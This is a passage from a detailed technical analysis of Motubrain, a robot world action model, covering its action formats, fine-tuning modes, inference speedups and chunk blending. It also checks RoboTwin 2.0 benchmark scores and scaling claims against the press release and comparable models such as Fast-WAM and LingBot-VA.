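Turning the coordinate axes changes the numbers for a movement, although moving the origin does not. If the second robot's first axis points left instead of forward, the movement in the example changes from (0.05, 0, 0.08) to (0, −0.05, 0.08), and the network would get two different answers for the same pour. This could easily happen with arms bolted to a torso at an angle, if each arm reports positions in the frame of its own base.

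Engineers can fix this by converting every recording to the same axes before training, and perhaps the team did. The report says only that the format improves compatibility between robots with different bodies and starting poses.

Plain subtraction has the advantage that upward motion is always recorded the same way, because the axes are shared. Lifting a bottle by eight centimeters gives +0.08 in the third number whether the gripper points down or sideways. In the gripper's own frame, the numbers for the same lift would change with the gripper's orientation, and the network would have to learn about gravity separately for each orientation.

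The team rescales only the gripper opening, not the other nine numbers, so a five-centimeter movement has the same value on every robot. But if the positions are in meters, a one-centimeter error adds just 0.0001 to the squared error, far less than a noticeable rotation error would. That seems risky for tasks such as putting a stem into a narrow vase.

### Tuning the model to one robot

After stage 2, the team tunes the model on recordings from the target robot. It does this twice from the same starting point, which produces two separate versions.

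The non-autoregressive mode predicts a whole window of video and actions from the current image. Each video token can attend to all the others in the window, including later ones. Training still adds noise to the current image half the time. After the robot acts, the model starts again from a new image, with no record of what came before.

The autoregressive mode is for long tasks. The team cuts each recording into non-overlapping chunks, and the network learns to predict each chunk from the ones before it. While it predicts chunk 3, it can attend to the instruction, the first image, the real video from chunks 1 and 2, and the noisy tokens of chunk 3. An attention mask hides everything later. The mask also lets the network train on all the chunks of a recording at once, because it hides the clean version of each chunk while the network predicts that chunk.

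Teacher forcing means training the network with real video as context instead of its own predictions. It often causes trouble for text and video generators, which have only their own output to continue from once training ends. Li and colleagues point out that a robot doesn't have this problem. By the time it plans chunk 3, its cameras have recorded what happened in chunks 1 and 2, so the context includes any slip of the bottle.

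Oddly, the autoregressive version is the one that drops the noise on the current image. LingBot-VA, the source of that technique, is itself autoregressive.

Both versions use asymmetric attention, so the network can stop updating the video partway through and finish only the actions. Tang and colleagues list Motubrain among the models in which video and actions influence each other, which is true of stage 2 but not of the versions that control robots.

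Their experiments do support keeping the remaining direction, from video to actions. They compared pairs of models that differed in whether action tokens could draw on the predicted video. Access to it raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 15 to 16 points but lowered it on RoboCasa-GR1 by 2 to 4 points. *Motus2*, from much the same group of researchers, reverses the direction once training moves to robots, so that the future video can draw on the actions but not the other way around.

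### Why the model has no record of its past actions

LingBot-VA's context also includes the robot's past actions. These are usually absolute poses, so a list of them also records where the arm has been.

Motubrain measures the actions in each chunk from a different starting pose. Suppose the gripper exactly reaches the position given by chunk 1's last action, (0.05, 0, 0.08) from the example. Chunk 2 starts there, so the same position is now (0, 0, 0). If the network received chunk 1's numbers unchanged, they would describe a point eight centimeters too high and five centimeters too far forward. The team says that including past actions would break the shared format.

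That's a fair reason but not a decisive one, because software could convert the old actions to the new starting pose, though it would have to do so for every chunk. Training on all chunks at once would then be awkward, since each would need its own version of the history, and the robot couldn't reuse earlier computations for those tokens.

Ye and colleagues also leave past actions out of DreamZero's autoregressive context, but their reason was to stop errors in earlier predicted actions from spreading to later ones. Real camera images don't have this weakness, since they show where the arm went rather than where the model predicted it would go. The same argument applies to Motubrain.

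The model loses any information the cameras miss. If an arm blocks the view of its own gripper for a second or two, the video might not show whether the gripper had closed, but past actions would.

### The press release describes a different recipe

ShengShu Technology's press release describes "a three-stage pipeline built on a six-layer data pyramid" and a "proprietary latent action framework" that extracts motion from video of people, simulations and robots without needing action labels. The technical report describes four data layers and doesn't mention latent actions.

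The release matches *Motus*, the paper on the previous model, almost word for word. The *Motus* abstract refers to a "three-phase training pipeline and six-layer data pyramid", and latent actions are the paper's main idea for learning from unlabeled video. The pyramid's six levels are web data, first-person human video, simulated data, task-agnostic data (a robot moving its arms at random), recordings from many robots and recordings from the target robot. Motubrain's pyramid leaves out the simulated and task-agnostic levels.

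Latent actions are an attempt to get something like a robot action out of ordinary video. The *Motus* researchers built them as follows:

1. A program called DPFlow computes the optical flow between frames, i.e. how far and in which direction each pixel has moved. When a hand tilts a bottle, the pixels of the bottle sweep through an arc and those of the wall stay put.
2. An autoencoder compresses this map of movement into four lists of 512 numbers.
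3. A small network reduces those 2,048 numbers to 14, about the size of a real action for a two-armed robot.

The 14 numbers are the latent action. To keep them close to real ones, the researchers trained the system on a mixture of 90% unlabeled data and 10% recordings with known robot actions, and minimized

loss = (error in rebuilding the flow) + λ_a·‖real action − predicted action‖² + β·(regularization)

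with λ_a = 1 and β = 0.000001. The middle term needs the labeled recordings. The last one lightly discourages extreme values.

A person and a robot tilting a bottle in front of similar cameras should produce similar optical flow, and so similar latent actions. Motus could therefore train its action network on video of people, then switch to real actions for the target robot. But optical flow also includes the camera's movement. When a person wearing a camera turns their head, every pixel moves, and the system has to learn that this motion didn't come from the hands.

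Motus trained its video network first, then the whole model on latent actions with its vision-language model frozen, then the whole model on the target robot. On RoboTwin's randomized scenes, success was 77.0% with no robot pre-training, 81.9% with the first stage alone and 87.0% with the first two. The gain from the second stage is some evidence that latent actions help, but that stage also added a lot of training. The pre-training data contained 27,500 RoboTwin recordings, the same number as in the set that all three versions later trained on, so part of the gain may come from training on the same demonstrations twice.

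Pre-training helped more on real robots. The average score, with partial credit for unfinished tasks, rose from 26% to 63% on one two-armed robot and from 27% to 59% on another. But on both robots, the version without pre-training was better at pressing the right key on a keyboard.

It's more likely that someone wrote the release from material about Motus than that Motubrain uses latent actions and the report doesn't mention them. The report describes in detail how the action branch learns from real gripper poses, so it would be strange to leave out a second format. Calling the method "proprietary" is also odd, since the researchers had published it and released the Motus code.

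The difference affects estimates of how much robot data such a model needs. With latent actions, unlabeled video also trains the action network. In the recipe the report describes, unlabeled video trains only the video branch, and the action branch learns only from recordings of robots. Other projects still use latent actions. *DreamDojo*, a world model for robots, used them to learn from 44,000 hours of first-person video.

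### What ShengShu has not disclosed

The *Motubrain* report doesn't give the hours of data at any level of the pyramid, the names of the pre-training datasets or the number of robot types. It also omits the loss weights λ_v and λ_a, the length of each pre-training stage and the computing power used. It doesn't specify whether the text stream is trained during the two pre-training stages.

Papers on other models give more detail about training. *Motus* lists about a million recordings, nearly three-quarters of them from the AgiBot collection. Its three training stages took roughly 8,000, 10,000 and 400 GPU hours, which 256 GPUs could complete in three days. These figures exclude the computing time used to train the video and language models it started from. Li and colleagues report about 16,000 hours of robot data for LingBot-VA.

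Motubrain's 50 to 100 demonstrations for a new humanoid are a fairly normal number for this kind of model. LingBot-VA needed about 50 for a new robot after training on 16,000 hours of robot data, and DreamZero adapted with 30 minutes of unstructured practice after about 500 hours. Similar models can therefore adapt with few demonstrations after very different amounts of robot data. ShengShu hasn't said whether Motubrain's total was closer to 500 hours or 16,000.

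## Running the model fast enough to control a robot

Without optimization, Motubrain takes 4.90 seconds per prediction. A robot that waited that long while pouring would overfill the glass before it could react. The Motubrain Team used five techniques to cut the time to 0.09 seconds, or about 11 predictions per second. Each prediction is a new plan containing a whole chunk of actions, so the robot's arms receive commands more often than 11 times per second.

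| Technique added | Denoising steps | Time per prediction | Gain from this technique | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4.90 s | | 1× |
| Fewer denoising steps | 30 | 2.90 s | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| Compilation | 30 | 0.98 s | 3.0× | 5.0× |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 30 | 0.88 s | 1.1× | 5.6× |
| Reuse of earlier predictions | 30, some skipped | 0.20 s | 4.4× | 24.5× |
| Action-only denoising | 30, mostly for actions alone | 0.09 s | 2.2× | 54.4× |

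The team measured each technique with those listed above it already applied, so the separate gains depend on the order. Action-only denoising would probably show a larger gain if it were added before the reuse of predictions, because both reduce the number of passes through the video network.

The total speedup also starts from a slow baseline, the uncompiled model. Few engineers would put a model like this on a robot without compiling it first. The last three techniques still make Motubrain about 11 times faster than the compiled version.

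### Making denoising cheaper

The first saving comes from the skewed noise levels in training, which the team sets with a "timeshift" of 6 for video and 1 for actions. The *Motubrain* report doesn't define the term, but it normally means

t = s·u / (1 + (s − 1)·u)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, s is the shift and t is the resulting noise level. With s = 1, t is just u. With s = 6, u = 0.5 gives t = 3/3.5, or 0.86, so if u is uniform, half of the video examples are at least 86% noise. The network gets a lot of practice at working out actions from video that has barely formed. According to the team, this let it cut the denoising steps from 50 to 30 without hurting performance.

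Ye and colleagues took the idea further with DreamZero-Flash, a version of DreamZero trained on video that is 87.5% noise on average so that it can run with a single denoising step. On a table-clearing task, ordinary DreamZero made 83% progress with four steps and 52% with one, while DreamZero-Flash made 74% with one. The standard errors on the one-step results are about ten points, so the improvement is promising but not certain.

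Compiling the model with PyTorch's torch.compile cuts the time per step from 95.0 to 32.7 milliseconds. Without compilation, the software sends the GPU a long series of small operations, each of which takes time to start and to read and write memory. The compiler merges many of them into a few larger operations that do essentially the same calculation.

8-bit arithmetic uses less precise versions of the network's weights. The format has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction, so values between 1 and 2 are spaced 0.125 apart, and a weight of 1.30 becomes 1.25. Each weight matrix has a scale factor that keeps its numbers within range. The GPU has less data to move, but the speedup is only about 10%, probably because the format speeds up only the large matrix multiplications.

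The biggest single gain comes from reusing earlier predictions, a technique the team took from DreamZero. After each step, the software compares the latest velocity with the one before:

similarity = (vₜ · vₜ₋₁) / (‖vₜ‖ · ‖vₜ₋₁‖)

A value of 1 means both point in the same direction. If the similarity is above a set threshold, the software skips the next few passes through the network and keeps using vₜ. In the earlier example of a wrist tilt that goes from 1.4 to 0.4 in ten steps, the velocity was 1.0 at every step, so the network could have computed it just once.

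The team doesn't disclose the threshold or the number of skipped passes. At 29.3 milliseconds each, about seven passes fit in 0.20 seconds, so Motubrain apparently skips more than three-quarters of the 30. Ye and colleagues cut 16 passes to 4 in the same way, and *WAMotor* (2026) also speeds up world action models by reusing velocities.

Skipping passes and using 8-bit arithmetic can both change the result. During joint denoising, the similarity test uses the video velocity, so it could pass while the planned grip on the bottle is still changing. The Motubrain Team calls the full speedup "essentially lossless" and reports that average success on RoboTwin and on real tasks changed by less than one percentage point, but it doesn't list success rates for each technique.

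The overview of the team's methods also mentions step distillation, which trains a model to denoise in a few steps instead of many. The rest of the report doesn't describe it or include it in the speed table. ShengShu's later models do use distillation.

### Why asymmetric attention lets the video stop early

If video and action tokens can attend to each other, as they do in stage 2 of training, the network has to rerun the whole video stream at every denoising step, even if the picture is already good enough. Each step changes the action tokens, and the video tokens attend to them in the middle layers, so the video tokens' keys and values change too.

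Asymmetric attention removes this dependence while still letting action tokens use information from the video. The video stream's computations then depend only on the current image, the instruction and the half-finished video. If the software stops updating the video partway through, none of these change, so the stream's keys and values stay the same at every remaining step. The network can compute them once and store them.

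Motubrain uses this as follows:

1. For the first N steps, it denoises video and actions together.
2. It freezes the video, runs the video and text streams once more, and stores their keys and values for every layer.
3. For the remaining steps, it runs only the action stream, whose queries draw on the stored keys and values.

If one pass costs C_v for video and text and C_a for actions, 30 joint steps cost

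30·C_v + 30·C_a

while freezing the video after N steps costs

(N + 1)·C_v + 30·C_a

If the action stream takes an eighth as much compute as the video stream, roughly the ratio of their parameter counts in Motus, and N is 2, the total falls from 33.75 to 6.75 times C_v, a fivefold reduction. Motubrain's measured gain is 2.2× because reusing predictions had already removed many of the video passes.

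This is workable because training with separate noise levels prepares the network to finish generating a wrist movement while the picture is still mostly noise. Training with one shared noise level would rarely have included that combination.

ShengShu hasn't published N, but the timing limits it. The network can run about three full passes in 0.09 seconds, and storing the keys and values takes most of one. That leaves time to compute at most about two joint steps, though the network may reuse their velocities for several more, so any predicted future the actions draw on is rough.

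Ye and colleagues found that generating only actions saved DreamZero very little time. DreamZero adds small encoders and decoders to one shared network, so even an action token must pass through the 14-billion-parameter video model. Motubrain's separate action stream avoids this, which may be one of the strongest practical reasons for using several streams.

### Moving while the next chunk is on its way

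Even a 0.09-second pause after every chunk would make the arms stutter, so Motubrain runs two loops at once. A controller carries out the current chunk at a fixed rate while the model computes the next one from the latest camera images.

Switching from one chunk to the next is difficult because the new chunk's first few actions are already out of date when it arrives, and the rest may follow a different plan. If the old chunk would move the bottle around the left side of a bowl and the new one around the right, switching between them could jerk the arm across the table.

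Motubrain's solution adapts real-time chunking, a method for VLAs from Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. It starts by converting the delay into controller steps:

d = ⌈δ / Δt⌉

Here δ is the time a prediction takes, Δt is the time between two controller steps, and the brackets mean rounding up. ShengShu doesn't give the controller's rate. At an assumed 30 Hz, a delay of 0.09 seconds is 2.7 steps, which rounds up to 3. A delay of 4.90 seconds is 147 steps.

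Real-time chunking needs chunks at least twice as long as the delay, so that the old chunk doesn't run out before the next one is ready. For Motubrain at full speed, the minimum is 6 steps, or 0.2 seconds of movement. Without the speedups, it would be 294 steps, and a robot that was pouring would follow a plan based on one set of images for almost ten seconds.

The first d actions of the new chunk cover the time when the robot is still following the old one, so Motubrain fixes them to the old values. After that it blends the two plans:

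blended action = wᵢ · old action + (1 − wᵢ) · new action

The weight wᵢ is 1 for i < d and 0 from the end of the blending window, L, onwards. In between,

wᵢ = 1 − ρ(e^ρ − 1)/(e − 1)

where ρ rises from 0 to 1 across the window. Take d = 3 and L = 11, with ρ = (i − 3)/8. The last column shows the weights that the formula from Black and colleagues gives for the same window:

| Position in the new chunk | Weight of the old plan in Motubrain | Weight in the original method |
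|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 11 and later | 0 | 0 |

Suppose someone has moved the glass, and for position 7 the old plan has a tilt of 40 degrees and the new plan has a tilt of 50. Motubrain's blend is 0.81 × 40 + 0.19 × 50, or 41.9 degrees. Motubrain follows its old plan for much longer than the original method does, which should make the robot move more steadily but respond more slowly.

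The two methods also use the weights differently. Black and colleagues apply them during denoising, to steer the network toward a new chunk that continues the old one as a whole. They warn that averaging two plans can produce an invalid one. For example, averaging a path to the left of the bowl with one to the right can give a path into it. The Motubrain Team says its blending takes place "before denoising", but its formula uses the new prediction, which exists only after denoising. If the formula is right, Motubrain's blending can also produce invalid plans, at least when the two plans differ a lot. Motubrain's software must also convert the old actions before blending them, because each chunk measures positions from a different starting pose.

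Steering requires an extra backward calculation through the network at every denoising step. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) avoids this by training the network to complete a chunk from its first few actions, which it receives without noise.

In experiments by Black and colleagues, a robot could strike a match despite delays of more than 0.3 seconds, and finished the same movement 20% faster than a robot that paused between chunks. The Motubrain Team has not published results comparing its blending with the original method or with a plain switch.

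### Uneven delays and shaky actions

The delay varies from one prediction to the next, especially over a network. Motubrain stores recent delays in a queue and plans for the longest. If the last five were 3, 3, 4, 7 and 3 steps, it fixes the first 7 actions of the next chunk. Underestimating the delay could cause a jump at the handover, while overestimating it only makes the robot slower to change its plan. A single slow reply can therefore slow replanning until its delay leaves the queue.

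Motubrain also smooths each chunk, again following DreamZero. The software doubles the number of points in the chunk, applies a Savitzky-Golay filter, then reduces the chunk to its original number of points. The filter fits a simple curve to a few neighboring points and replaces the middle one with the curve's value. Given planned tilts of 10, 20, 33, 40 and 50 degrees, a common five-point version would change the middle value from 33 to about 31.5. It would leave evenly spaced tilts of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 degrees unchanged.

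Finally, the software adds intermediate points to match the controller's rate. If the model plans 10 actions per second and the controller runs at 30 Hz, each planned interval becomes three controller steps, and the movement keeps its intended speed.

### What 11 Hz leaves out

Motubrain runs on cloud GPUs, not on the robot. The team doesn't name the GPU or say whether the 0.09 seconds include the trip across the network. Black and colleagues cite 13 milliseconds of network delay for a VLA on a good wired connection and expect more than 20 in realistic conditions. Adding 20 milliseconds to Motubrain's time would raise the delay from three steps to four at 30 Hz, which can easily be handled. A dropped connection is more serious, since the robot has no actions to follow once it finishes the current chunk.

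The team also makes the generous claim that 11 Hz exceeds typical human reaction speed. A person typically reacts to something they see in about a quarter of a second. If the glass tips over just after the cameras record an image, the robot has to finish a prediction based on that image and then make another before it can respond, which takes up to 0.18 seconds plus any network delay. With the eight-step window in the example, the new plan takes another 0.27 seconds to fully replace the old one.

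A bigger gap in the evidence is that the speed table covers only the non-autoregressive mode, while Motubrain achieved its best RoboTwin scores, about four percentage points higher, in the autoregressive mode. The autoregressive mode may be just as fast. Ye and colleagues found that an autoregressive DreamZero ran three to four times faster than one that predicted a whole window, because it could reuse stored computations for past images. But attention requires more computation as those stored results accumulate during a task. ShengShu has published no timings for Motubrain's autoregressive mode.

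DreamZero is the closest comparison for speed. Ye and colleagues cut the time for each run of the model from 5.7 seconds to 0.15, or about 7 Hz, on two of NVIDIA's GB200 data center chips. They note that VLAs can run at over 20 Hz on consumer graphics cards. World action models are now much closer to VLAs in speed, but they still need more computation because they predict video.

### Does the robot need to predict video at all?

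Skipping video generation altogether saves the most computation. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a world action model needs to predict the future while it controls a robot, or gets most of the benefit from having learned to do so in training.

Fast-WAM combines Wan 2.2, the video model in Motus, with a 1-billion-parameter action network. It is trained to predict both future video and actions, but its action tokens can draw only on the current image and the instruction. It can therefore omit the future video tokens at run time. The video network processes the current image once, and the action network uses the result for its ten denoising steps.

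Yuan and colleagues compared this with three variants of the same model. One denoises video and actions together, another generates the video first, and the third never learns to predict video. These are the average success rates on RoboTwin and on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for one-armed robots:

| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, no video at run time | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
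| Video first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video in training either | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Skipping video generation at run time barely reduced performance, but removing video from training lowered the RoboTwin score by 8 points. On a real robot folding towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 810 for the version that generated video first.

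The results varied widely by task. In RoboTwin's standard scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62% of attempts and the joint version in 3%, but the joint version moved a can next to a pot more reliably, in 97% of attempts against 90%. Motus gained three points on RoboTwin from generating the video, so whether this step helps may also depend on how a model is trained.

These results were a strong argument against doing the extra work for scenes like those in the robot's training data. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) later tested changed scenes. They used Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings to compare versions with and without future video. They also built a third version, Simple-WAM, which includes the future video tokens but leaves them as pure noise and runs the video network only once.

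| Test | Video denoised | No future video | Future video left as noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% | not listed |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| Only ten demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| New tasks, video without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |

The last row matters most for Motubrain because its training depends heavily on video without actions. The video network learns from this video what a new task looks like. If the action network can draw on the predicted future, it can turn that knowledge into movement, but otherwise the video is almost useless for the new task.

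Pure noise helps because the video network has to estimate what will happen next to predict the first velocity, and the action tokens can use that estimate from inside the network. Zhou and colleagues also tested a fully trained model, stopping the video denoising after different numbers of steps. The first pass brought nearly all the benefit, and the other nine added less than two percentage points. When they replaced the noise with zeros, success on new tasks fell from 97.2% to 9.8%, probably because the video network had never learned to work with such input. Simple-WAM took 74.7 milliseconds, compared with 62.0 with no future video and 286.9 with full denoising.

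Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) report an even larger gap in *iWAM*. They trained models on DROID, a varied collection of real robot recordings, and tested them in places the models had not seen. In simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of trials, against 96.7% for a version that generated video first. On real robots, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. But the lack of future video can't be the whole explanation, because π0.5, which generates none, reached 65.0% in the same simulation. However, π0.5 had much more training on robot data.

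Kapoor and colleagues are less confident than Zhou and colleagues that one ordinary pass is enough. The first pass produces only an average of the likely futures, from which the action network can't determine whether to go left or right of the bowl. On DROID, a model that learned actions from one such pass fitted the recorded movements poorly, although the same approach worked well on LIBERO.

The paper's own model, iWAM, learns to convert noise to video, or video to noise, in one pass. During training, it converts each recorded future into the noise that would have produced it. It then makes one pass from that noise toward the video, and the action network learns from what the video network computes during that pass, so the actions always match the future they are paired with. At run time, iWAM starts from random noise and needs one video pass. It reached 93.3% in the DROID simulation, with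 about a sixth of the delay of full video generation.

The first denoising steps may also leave out information a robot needs. *DIDO* (2026) decoded video at different stages of denoising and found that the background formed early, while the gripper and the object it was handling stayed blurred until later. Using the later stages improved the robot's success. *DIDO* distilled a four-step video model into one step, with extra training on where the gripper and object would go. This cut the delay from 871 to 108 milliseconds, with 91.9% success on RoboTwin.

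Robbyant's LingBot-VA 2.0 still predicts the future, but does so while the robot is moving to reduce delays. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model predicts upcoming video and corrects the prediction with each new camera image. The paper reports a peak execution rate of 225 Hz, but that probably counts individual actions, so it isn't comparable with Motubrain's 11 predictions per second.

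Given these results, Motubrain's compromise looks sensible. It keeps the future video tokens and runs at least one pass on them, which avoids Fast-WAM's main weakness, and its training with very noisy video resembles Simple-WAM's. It is unclear whether such brief processing of the video tokens is enough when the robot has to grip something unfamiliar.

The team's claim of a lossless speedup doesn't settle that. Part of the evidence comes from RoboTwin, where even the randomized test scenes resemble 25,000 of the training demonstrations. Fast-WAM lost no performance there either. A better test would use kitchens, bottles and glasses that were absent from the training data, and vary the number of joint steps.

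## Choosing actions: the RoboTwin 2.0 results

Most of the evidence on how well Motubrain chooses actions comes from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The tasks include clicking a bell, opening a microwave, stacking three bowls, and handing a block from one gripper to the other. Each attempt counts as either a success or a failure, with no partial credit.

### Fifty tasks, with 550 demonstrations of each

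*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of test scene, clean and randomized. A randomized scene adds clutter and varies the surface textures, lighting, table height and wording of the instruction. The clutter never includes objects that resemble the target, so the robot doesn't have to tell the right mug from a similar one.

A language model writes the code that generates the demonstrations for each task. The simulator runs the code ten times, and a second model checks the runs for mistakes so that the first can correct the code. The resulting demonstrations are probably more uniform than human ones, and so easier to imitate. They are also realistic enough to be useful outside the simulator. When Chen and colleagues added 1,000 of them to ten real demonstrations, a real robot's average success rate on four tasks rose from 17% to 41%.

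In the original test, a model learned one task at a time from 50 clean demonstrations, then made 100 attempts in clean scenes and 100 in randomized ones. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in 46.4% of clean attempts and 16.3% of randomized ones. The official leaderboard requires the same 50 clean demonstrations per task, according to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*.

The Motubrain Team used a much larger training set, as many recent papers do. It tuned one model on all 50 tasks together, with 2,500 demonstrations from clean scenes (50 per task) and 25,000 from randomized ones (500 per task). The randomized demonstrations had the same kinds of clutter and lighting as the test. With a training set of this kind, π0 scores 58.4% in randomized scenes instead of 16.3%.

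Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, call this the in-domain setting. They also collected scores for models tuned only on the 2,500 clean demonstrations. These are the success rates in randomized scenes:

| Model | Type | Tuned on clean and randomized scenes | Tuned on clean scenes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 91.8% | 1.9% |
| StarVLA | VLA | 88.3% | 3.2% |
| X-VLA | VLA | 72.8% | 20.9% |
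| π0.5 | VLA | 76.8% | 46.0% |
| OpenWAM-α | WAM | 93.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | VLA | 94.0% | 69.4% |

When trained only on clean scenes, Fast-WAM drops from near the top to almost complete failure in unfamiliar scenes. Part of the drop comes from having one-eleventh as much data, but its score in clean scenes fell much less, from 91.9% to 77.8%, so most of the drop must come from the unfamiliar scenes. The *Motubrain* report doesn't include a test with clean-only training, so its RoboTwin score mainly measures how well the model learned the 50 tasks it was trained on.

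### Motubrain's scores

Motubrain learned those tasks very well. The *Motubrain* report compares it with eleven other models, including these:

| Model | Type | Clean | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLA | 82.7% | 76.8% |
| StarVLA | VLA | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Motus | WAM | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| LingBot-VA | WAM | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Motubrain | WAM | 95.8% | 96.1% |

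In randomized scenes Motubrain fails 3.9% of the time, less than half as often as Fast-WAM or LingBot-VA. Luck in the test can't explain the gap. With 100 attempts at each of 50 tasks, the standard error of an average near 96% is about

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 5,000) ≈ 0.003

or 0.3 percentage points. Scores can also differ between training runs of the same model, and the report doesn't measure that.

The press release gives a single average of 96.0, the same as the randomized average printed in the report's table of individual tasks. The scores in that table actually average 96.08, which rounds to the 96.1 given elsewhere.

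Motubrain succeeded in every attempt on 24 tasks in clean scenes and 25 in randomized ones. The table below shows some of its strongest and weakest tasks, with the clean score first:

| Task | π0.5 | Motus | LingBot-VA | Fast-WAM | Motubrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Microwave | 34 / 77 | 95 / 91 | 82 / 86 | 62 / 45 | 100 / 100 |
| Blocks Ranking Size | 49 / 26 | 75 / 63 | 94 / 96 | 94 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
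| Handover Block | 66 / 57 | 86 / 73 | 99 / 78 | 95 / 81 | 100 / 95 |
| Put Bottles Dustbin | 84 / 79 | 81 / 79 | 87 / 91 | 95 / 90 | 87 / 87 |
| Turn Switch | 62 / 54 | 84 / 78 | 44 / 45 | 61 / 59 | 82 / 84 |
| Hanging Mug | 18 / 17 | 38 / 38 | 40 / 28 | 58 / 62 | 55 / 43 |

The team says the gains are clearest in handovers, hinged objects and precise placement. In Handover Block, for example, the two grippers have to meet in the air, and the second must close before the first opens. LingBot-VA is nearly perfect at this task in clean scenes but drops to 78% in randomized ones, while Motubrain drops only to 95%.

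Motubrain's worst task is Hanging Mug, which accounts for 57 of its 196 failures in randomized scenes, or 29%. The robot has to hang a mug by its handle, so a small error in position or angle makes the attempt fail. The training loss may put too little weight on small position errors. Fast-WAM succeeded 62% of the time on this task in randomized scenes, compared with 43% for Motubrain. That difference is probably real, since the standard error for a single task is about five points. The two models' scores in clean scenes, 58% and 55%, are too close to show which is better.

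### What pre-training and the autoregressive mode add

The team also trained versions of Motubrain with parts left out. Four of them form a neat grid (clean score first):

| | Without pre-training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autoregressive mode | 89.6 / 89.5 | 91.9 / 92.3 |
| Autoregressive mode | 91.5 / 91.3 | 95.8 / 96.1 |

Pre-training adds 4.3 to 4.8 points in the autoregressive mode and 2.3 to 2.8 in the non-autoregressive mode. Switching to the autoregressive mode adds almost 4 points to the pre-trained model and almost 2 to the model without pre-training. If the two gains simply added up, the full model would score about 94%. It scores two points more, so pre-training and the autoregressive mode seem to reinforce each other.

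The report doesn't explain why. The autoregressive version gets the video of earlier chunks as context, which could help it determine how far a task has progressed or whether a block has slipped. Pre-training on long recordings of two-armed robots may teach the network to use that history better. But the autoregressive mode also removes the noise from the current image, so access to earlier video isn't the only difference between the two versions.

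A fifth version, the non-autoregressive model without pre-training or the bridge, scores 89.1% and 88.8%. Adding the bridge therefore raises the success rate by 0.5 to 0.7 points. With 10,000 attempts per version, the standard error of that difference is about 0.4 points, so the bridge may have no effect.

Even the version without pre-training scores 91.5% and 91.3%, nearly equal to LingBot-VA, which did have robot pre-training. Most of what a model needs for RoboTwin evidently comes from the 27,500 demonstrations and its video model.

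"Without pre-training" presumably means skipping the two robot-related stages and starting from Vidu, though the report doesn't say so explicitly. An experiment in *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this reading more likely. After one pass through the RoboTwin data, Fast-WAM scored 87.8% and 86.4% when it started with its video generator's weights, and 66.1% and 62.3% when it didn't. Motubrain would therefore probably have scored much lower than 91% if it had started from random weights.

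Robot pre-training may be worth more to Motubrain than the four or five points it adds on RoboTwin. Wang and colleagues compared a model trained from scratch on RoboTwin with versions pre-trained on 600 hours of robot data or on a mixture of robot data and first-person video. Pre-training helped modestly in familiar scenes and strongly in unfamiliar ones. Robot data alone worked best in familiar scenes, while the mixtures worked better in unfamiliar ones. Motubrain's pre-training also uses a mixture, but its team tested the effect only in familiar scenes.

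Motubrain probably loses very little on RoboTwin by having no vision-language model. In *OpenWAM*, Wang and colleagues added one to a network with separate video and action streams, and average success rose from 92.4% to 92.6%. The loss could be larger in a kitchen with three similar bottles, where the robot would have to work out which one the instruction means.

### The scaling curves and the two scores for π0.5

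ShengShu bases its claim that Motubrain improves with more training tasks on a curve in the report. For each point, the team trained the model on a certain number of RoboTwin tasks until its success rate levelled off. According to ShengShu's press release, Motubrain's success rate rose steadily to about 92% with all 50 tasks, while π0.5 "declined to roughly 68%".

A second curve shows results for different numbers of demonstrations, drawn evenly from every task. With all 27,500, Motubrain reaches about 92%, Motus 85% and π0.5 68%.

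These numbers don't match the main comparison:

| Model | Average in the main comparison | End of the scaling curves |
|---|---|---|
| Motubrain, autoregressive | 96.0% | – |
| Motubrain, non-autoregressive | 92.1% | about 92% |
| Motus | 87.8% | about 85% |
| π0.5 | 79.8% | about 68% |

For Motubrain there is a simple explanation. The curves almost certainly use the non-autoregressive mode, whose scores they match.

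The gap of 12 points for π0.5 is harder to explain. The 82.7% and 76.8% in the main comparison also appear in the papers by Wang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, so each group probably copied them from an already published result. The scaling curves needed new training runs at every size, which the Motubrain Team must have done itself. The settings it used may have suited π0.5 less well than the team's own models. The team doesn't describe how it trained π0.5 or mention the discrepancy.

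With the higher score, Motubrain's lead over π0.5 at the end of the curve would shrink from 24 points to 12. The decline in π0.5's score would also be smaller, and would disappear if its curve began below 80%. ShengShu's contrast between a model that improves with more tasks and one that gets worse therefore depends heavily on how well the team trained π0.5.

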